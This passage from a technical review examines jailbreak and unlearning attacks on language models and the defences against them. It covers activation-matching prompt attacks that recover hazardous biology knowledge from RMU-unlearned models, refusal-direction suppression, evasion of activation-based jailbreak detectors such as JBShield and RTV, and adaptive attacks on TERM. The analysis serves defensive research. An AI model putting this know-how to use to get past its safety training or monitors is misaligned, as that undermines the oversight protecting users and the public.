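Earlier studies had found GCG ineffective against RMU, and *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) offers a mathematical reason. If the training worked perfectly, the activation at the changed layer would be the same vector, c n, for every hazardous prompt with any suffix. The later layers would compute the same output, and the gradient with respect to the suffix would be zero. In practice the activation differs from c n by a small error, so the gradient is close to zero and GCG's shortlist of token swaps becomes unreliable.

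If this argument is right, J (the derivative of the activations with respect to the input in the earlier chain rule) is nearly zero, so an activation loss at that layer or a later one would have the same problem. GCG's exact trials wouldn't help much either, because every candidate would have nearly the same loss.

In the extreme case of this argument, though, no suffix could defeat the model, which would be real robustness rather than masking. Telling the two apart requires finding out whether any prompt can recover the knowledge.

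#### A prompt attack adapted to RMU

Łucki and colleagues found such prompts with an attack based on FLRT, which matches the attacked model's activations to those of a compliant copy. Their reference was the original Zephyr model, from before unlearning. The matching loss is

L = mean of ‖h_attacked(prefix, question, answer so far) − h_orig(prefix, question, answer so far)‖²,

where the mean runs over tokens and over layers 5, 6 and 7, the layers that RMU had changed.

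Unlike in FLRT, the reference model also reads the adversarial text, so the target changes as the search alters the prefix. In tests, this worked much better, but it lets both models' activations drift from those the original model would have on the plain question.

The attacks also put the adversarial text before the question. A prefix can change the activations of the question and stop the noise from starting, but a suffix comes too late to do this because the question may already have triggered the noise. For the same reason, the loss covers the question as well as the answer and gives more weight to early tokens.

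The table compares this attack with two other ways of recovering the knowledge.

| Method | What it changes | Accuracy on the biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU model without an attack | Nothing | 29.9% |
| Prompt attack with the matching loss | The prompt | 53.9% |
| Fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set | The weights | 62.4% |
| Directional ablation | Activations during the run | 64.7% |
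| Original model | Not applicable | 64.4% |

Only the 53.9% accuracy came from optimising an activation loss. That result closes about 70% of the accuracy gap between the RMU model and the original. The researchers optimised the prefix on just six questions, so it must also work on many others. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, the attack raised accuracy from 27.7% to 35.3%, compared with 42.6% for the original model.

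Fine-tuning and ablation show that the knowledge was still in the weights. Fine-tuning on five texts about the hazardous subject could have taught the model something, but fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set also brought accuracy to 61.6%. Ablation restored full accuracy without teaching the model anything. RMU may be especially easy to undo this way because it pushes all hazardous activations towards the same vector. Circuit breakers have no such shared target, and fixed edits have worked poorly against them.

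#### How much of the gain came from the loss

The prompt attack shows that an activation loss can succeed even when it is computed from the layers that the defence altered. The gradient must have been informative in at least some places, because the search relied on it.

It is less clear whether the activation loss was necessary, because Łucki and colleagues changed the loss, the search method and the position of the adversarial text together. The attack also appears to keep FLRT's target-token term. A run with the same search and kind of prefix, but only the target-token loss, would have isolated the effect of the activation loss. They warn that noise in the residual stream misleads standard GCG, so testing with GCG alone can make this kind of unlearning look stronger than it is.

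Activation matching also worked on two models whose training did not target activations. One had learned to give hazardous answers a low probability, and its accuracy rose from 29.5% to 46.0%. The other had learned to refuse, and its accuracy rose from 27.9% to 49.0%. The gain on RMU, which scrambles activations, was larger at 24 points, but that attack had extra adaptations.

Another experiment by Łucki and colleagues comes closer to showing how much the activations themselves help. They made small changes to the text of the questions. Changes at regular intervals hardly affected accuracy, but accuracy improved greatly when a program chose where to make them using the cosine similarity between each token's activation and an "unlearning" direction. The activations therefore contained useful information about where to edit. However, the experiment compared these edits with unguided ones, and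 edits guided by the model's output might have worked too.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also overstates how useful the recovered model would be. With some prefixes it could discuss the questions, but its answers were often wrong and overconfident. The prefixes with the highest accuracy did not always restore its ability to converse.

### Training with disturbed activations

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and teaches it to respond correctly anyway. Mazeika and colleagues found that running GCG at every training step is slow. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids GCG's search over tokens by perturbing the activations directly.

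He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: E[ ℓ(f(x), y) + λ max ℓ(f(x; H′), y) ], with the maximum over all H′ within ε of H.

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt and y is the correct response. H contains the activations at a chosen layer, and f(x; H′) is the output when H′ replaces H. The loss ℓ is high when the output is wrong. The inner maximisation searches for the small disturbance to H that increases the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that disturbance.

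Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal component is above 1, and a harmful request produces a component of 3. A disturbance of up to 1 leaves the component at 2 or more, so the model still refuses, but a disturbance of up to 3 can reduce it to 0, and the model then complies. To keep the model refusing, training with ε = 3 would have to raise the component for such requests, lower the threshold, or get the model to refuse for some other reason as well.

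LAT differs from training against activation losses, though the two are easy to confuse. LAT's inner search changes activations and scores each change by its effect on the output, while a prompt search with an activation loss changes tokens and scores the resulting activations.

The training could still protect against such a search. If training found the exact inner maximum, the model would respond correctly to any prompt that moved its activations at the chosen layer by less than ε, whichever loss was used to find the prompt. In practice, training only approximates the maximum in a limited number of gradient steps. A suffix can also move the activations further than ε, and it adds token positions that the original request doesn't have.

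#### Simulating the loss of the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when its refusal direction is ablated. This disturbance is known in advance, so the method does not search for the worst one. It recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps from 32 sampled harmful and harmless instructions, because the direction can change as the model learns.

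This defence targets direction-suppression losses almost exactly. If ablation sets the refusal component to zero, the defence trains the model to refuse in the same state that a squared-projection loss is designed to produce. A suffix could then reduce the loss to zero and still get a refusal.

The defence may not protect against every activation loss. A signed loss pushes the component along the refusal direction below zero, whereas ablation only sets it to zero. The model might also learn to refuse using a second direction. An attacker who recomputed the refusal direction on the defended model, or matched a whole activation vector, could then suppress this second direction, which the training had left in place. Recomputing the direction during training makes this harder, but a new average direction after four steps does not cover every direction in a refusal cone at once.

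It remains unclear whether refusal-feature adversarial training withstands a prompt search with an activation loss.

#### Results from 2026

LAT takes less computation than a search over tokens, but still a lot. He and colleagues estimate that an inner search of eight steps accounts for about two-thirds of the computation. They reduced the computation for each training step by 29.6% on average, with a moderate loss of robustness. They achieved part of this reduction by computing the disturbances on a smaller version of the model, with a quarter of the neurons in its MLP blocks removed, and then applying them to the full model.

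They studied suffix attacks on models that classify text, so the results may not carry over to chat models. Their defence adds a small trained correction to the activations. Correcting only the last token was ineffective, which is relevant to any defence that works on activations. Suppose an attack shifts an earlier token's activation by (2, 0), and the correction restores the last token perfectly. If the last token gives half its attention to the earlier one and attention simply averages activations, the last token's attention output in the next layer still shifts by (1, 0). Correcting a window of tokens, in layers away from the final ones, worked much better. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' evidence that suffixes work by passing information to later tokens.

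*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared LAT with several other defences on four chat models. The tests used twelve jailbreaks that wrap a request in a template or reword it, along with PAIR, which revises its prompts in response to the model's replies. LAT reached the highest safety score on three of the models. On Llama 3.1 8B it was about as safe as the researchers' own defence, but it damaged the model's general abilities more. None of the thirteen attacks uses an activation loss, so the comparison provides little evidence of how well LAT would resist one that does.

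Assogba and colleagues gave circuit breakers a low score for general usefulness, mainly because the replies were not fluent. But they rated fluency on replies to harmful requests, which circuit breakers are designed to answer with nonsense.

Their own defence, CC-Delta, uses a sparse autoencoder to find units that change when a jailbreak surrounds a harmful request, then shifts those units back. At a given strength, this amounts to adding one fixed vector v to the activations at one layer:

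h′ = h + v.

Adding a constant to the activations doesn't change their derivative with respect to the input, J, so the shift itself shouldn't mask the gradients of an activation loss at that layer. Finding out whether any prompt can offset the shift would take a new search on the defended model.

### Detectors that read activations

A detector leaves the model as it is and computes a score from its activations. If the score is too high, the system can block the prompt. An attack then has to get a harmful answer without triggering the detector.

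*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) shows that lowering a prompt's refusal component does not make it look harmless by every other measure. JBShield is a detector that checks the model's activations for two concepts, each at one layer. On Llama 3 8B, a GCG search that only suppressed the refusal direction found a candidate suffix for nearly every request. JBShield flagged almost all of them, and between 1% and 6% succeeded, depending on the layers and requests.

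Attackers who know how a detector works have nevertheless evaded JBShield and other earlier detectors.

#### Representation trajectory verification

Derya and Sunar's own detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), builds on an inconsistency they saw in the prompts from their attack on JBShield. The search had moved the activations away from the harmful side at layer 18, but they had moved back by the last layer. Ordinary prompts, whether harmless or harmful, stayed on one side at both layers. Winninger and colleagues had seen a similar reversal when a loss covered only one middle layer.

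RTV measures this pattern with the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction of its layer:

F(ℓ, p) = cos(r(ℓ), h(ℓ, p)).

It uses three layers and the last five tokens of the prompt, which gives 15 numbers. Derya and Sunar call these the prompt's fingerprint, f. From 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts they compute a mean fingerprint μ and a covariance matrix Σ for each group. The matrix records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. The Mahalanobis distance from a group is

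d(f) = √( (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) ).

This distance is large when a fingerprint breaks the group's usual pattern. For example, two numbers might each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both about 1.4 from the mean by ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5, because the second point has one number high and the other low.

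The detector computes a prompt's distance to the harmless group and to the harmful group and keeps the smaller one. It flags the prompt only if that distance is above a threshold, meaning the prompt resembles neither group. A plain harmful request should therefore pass, and the system relies on the model to refuse it.

#### Detection results

On 164 prompts from Derya and Sunar's own attack, RTV had an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RTV caught all 164 attack prompts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, and 81% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%.

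These error rates matter because attacks are usually rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a detector with a 5% error rate raises about 50 false alarms for each attack it catches. The choice of attack prompts also favoured the detector, because their activations had inspired its design.

RTV's detection rate varied more across nine other attacks, each tested with 50 prompts and no new calibration. It caught every prompt from five of them, but only 88% from GCG, 72% from AutoDAN and 58% from PAIR. PAIR produces natural-sounding prompts, whose activations look much like those of harmless requests. JBShield did better on all three, but it is calibrated on examples of each type of attack, whereas RTV needs no jailbreak examples.

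#### When the attacker knows about RTV

Derya and Sunar also tested RTV against attacks designed with full knowledge of it. The best one succeeded on 7 of 100 requests and took 13 times as many search steps as their earlier attack on JBShield. None of the prompts from the JBShield attack succeeded against RTV. The model stopped refusing about 95% of the time, so most of the attacks failed because of the detector.

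That is encouraging for the defence, but errors in the printed formulas make the 7% hard to interpret. Derya and Sunar define the refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless average, as Arditi and colleagues do, and print the refusal loss as

L = −cos(r, h).

Lowering this loss raises the cosine, which moves the activation towards refusal. Their description has it moving the activation away from refusal.

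The reported cosines are positive for harmless prompts and negative for harmful ones. But with r defined as harmful minus harmless, the harmful prompts used to compute it must have a larger average projection onto it than the harmless ones. The experiments therefore probably used a direction with the opposite sign, in which case the loss did what the researchers intended.

But a reversed direction would undermine their account of why RTV is hard to evade. They argue that suppressing refusal makes a prompt's fingerprint less like that of a harmless prompt, so the attacker's two aims conflict. If the direction points towards harmlessness, raising the cosine at layer 18 makes that part of the fingerprint more like a harmless prompt's. Any conflict would have to come from the other layers and positions.

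As printed, the part of the loss meant to help the attack avoid detection works against that purpose. If the code contains the same error, the 7% figure underestimates what an informed attacker could do. If the error is only in the paper, the result is still valid, but it covers only one model, Llama 3 8B, and one kind of search. Successful searches took 181 steps on average, while the average over all requests was 515 out of a maximum of 600. A longer search might therefore add few successes, but a better loss could add more.

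### Reusing the same attack prompts

RTV's rate was zero on old prompts but 7% on new ones, so it matters whether researchers repeat the search for each defence. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much stronger headline results for their defence in *TERM*, but they tested it only on a fixed set of attack prompts.

TERM changes activations while the model writes its reply, without using a refusal direction. It monitors how widely one layer spreads its attention. If a head gives the weights p₁ to p_K to K tokens, the normalised entropy is

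H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K.

Equal attention to every token gives H = 1, and attention to a single token gives H = 0. TERM compares the average entropy during the reply with its value at the end of the prompt. As long as attention stays more spread out than it was in the prompt, a control signal C builds up. This signal then scales what the layer adds to the residual stream at recent positions:

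new vector = old vector + ω × (attention output + MLP output), with ω = 1 − βC,

where β sets the strength and ω cannot go below −1. If the old vector is (3, 4) and the layer would add (2, 0), the result is (5, 4) when ω is 1, (3, 4) when ω is 0, and (1, 4) when ω is −1.

The table shows the share of attacks that failed, averaged over seven types of jailbreak, and the share of harmless but sensitive-looking requests that the model refused.

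| Model | Attacks that failed, no defence | Attacks that failed, TERM | Harmless requests refused, no defence | Harmless requests refused, TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.1% | 97.0% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.4% | 98.4% | 5.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 89.3% | 13.7% | 6.8% |

Of the eight defences compared, TERM had the best averages on all three models. Refusals of harmless requests fell, so it did not achieve this by refusing more of everything. The benefit varied on other models. The share of failed attacks rose from 44.6% to 87.0% on Qwen3 1.7B but only from 66.7% to 68.4% on Qwen3 8B. On Llama 3.1, the defence depended heavily on its ability to reverse a layer's contribution. When Dang and colleagues prevented ω from going below zero, the share of failed attacks fell to 41.7%, close to the figure with no defence.

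The tests of TERM used identical prompts for the undefended and defended models. This is reasonable for a handwritten template, because an attacker would send the same template to either model. GCG and AutoDAN, however, search for prompts that suit a particular model. Reusing their prompts tests whether TERM disrupts existing attacks, but not whether it stops an attacker who has the defended model's weights and runs the search again with TERM switched on.

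The GCG prompts were also weak against the undefended models, succeeding 40% of the time on Llama 3.1, 12% on Qwen 2.5 and 10% on Gemma 2. With TERM, the rates were 0%, 0% and 8%. The undefended rate on Gemma was so low that there was almost no room to measure an improvement, and on all three models the low rates with TERM could be due to fragile prompts rather than a strong defence.

Comparing defences on a fixed set of attack prompts can overrate a defence that blocks those prompts but that a new search would easily defeat. It can also underrate one that lets some old prompts through but makes new ones hard to find. Snare stopped every suffix found on the undefended model, and its developers also tested it by rerunning GCG with knowledge of the defence.

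Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. Searching for new prompts against TERM would test it more severely than reusing the old ones, even if the search kept the target-token loss. A matching search with an activation loss would show whether optimising activations gives an attacker any advantage.
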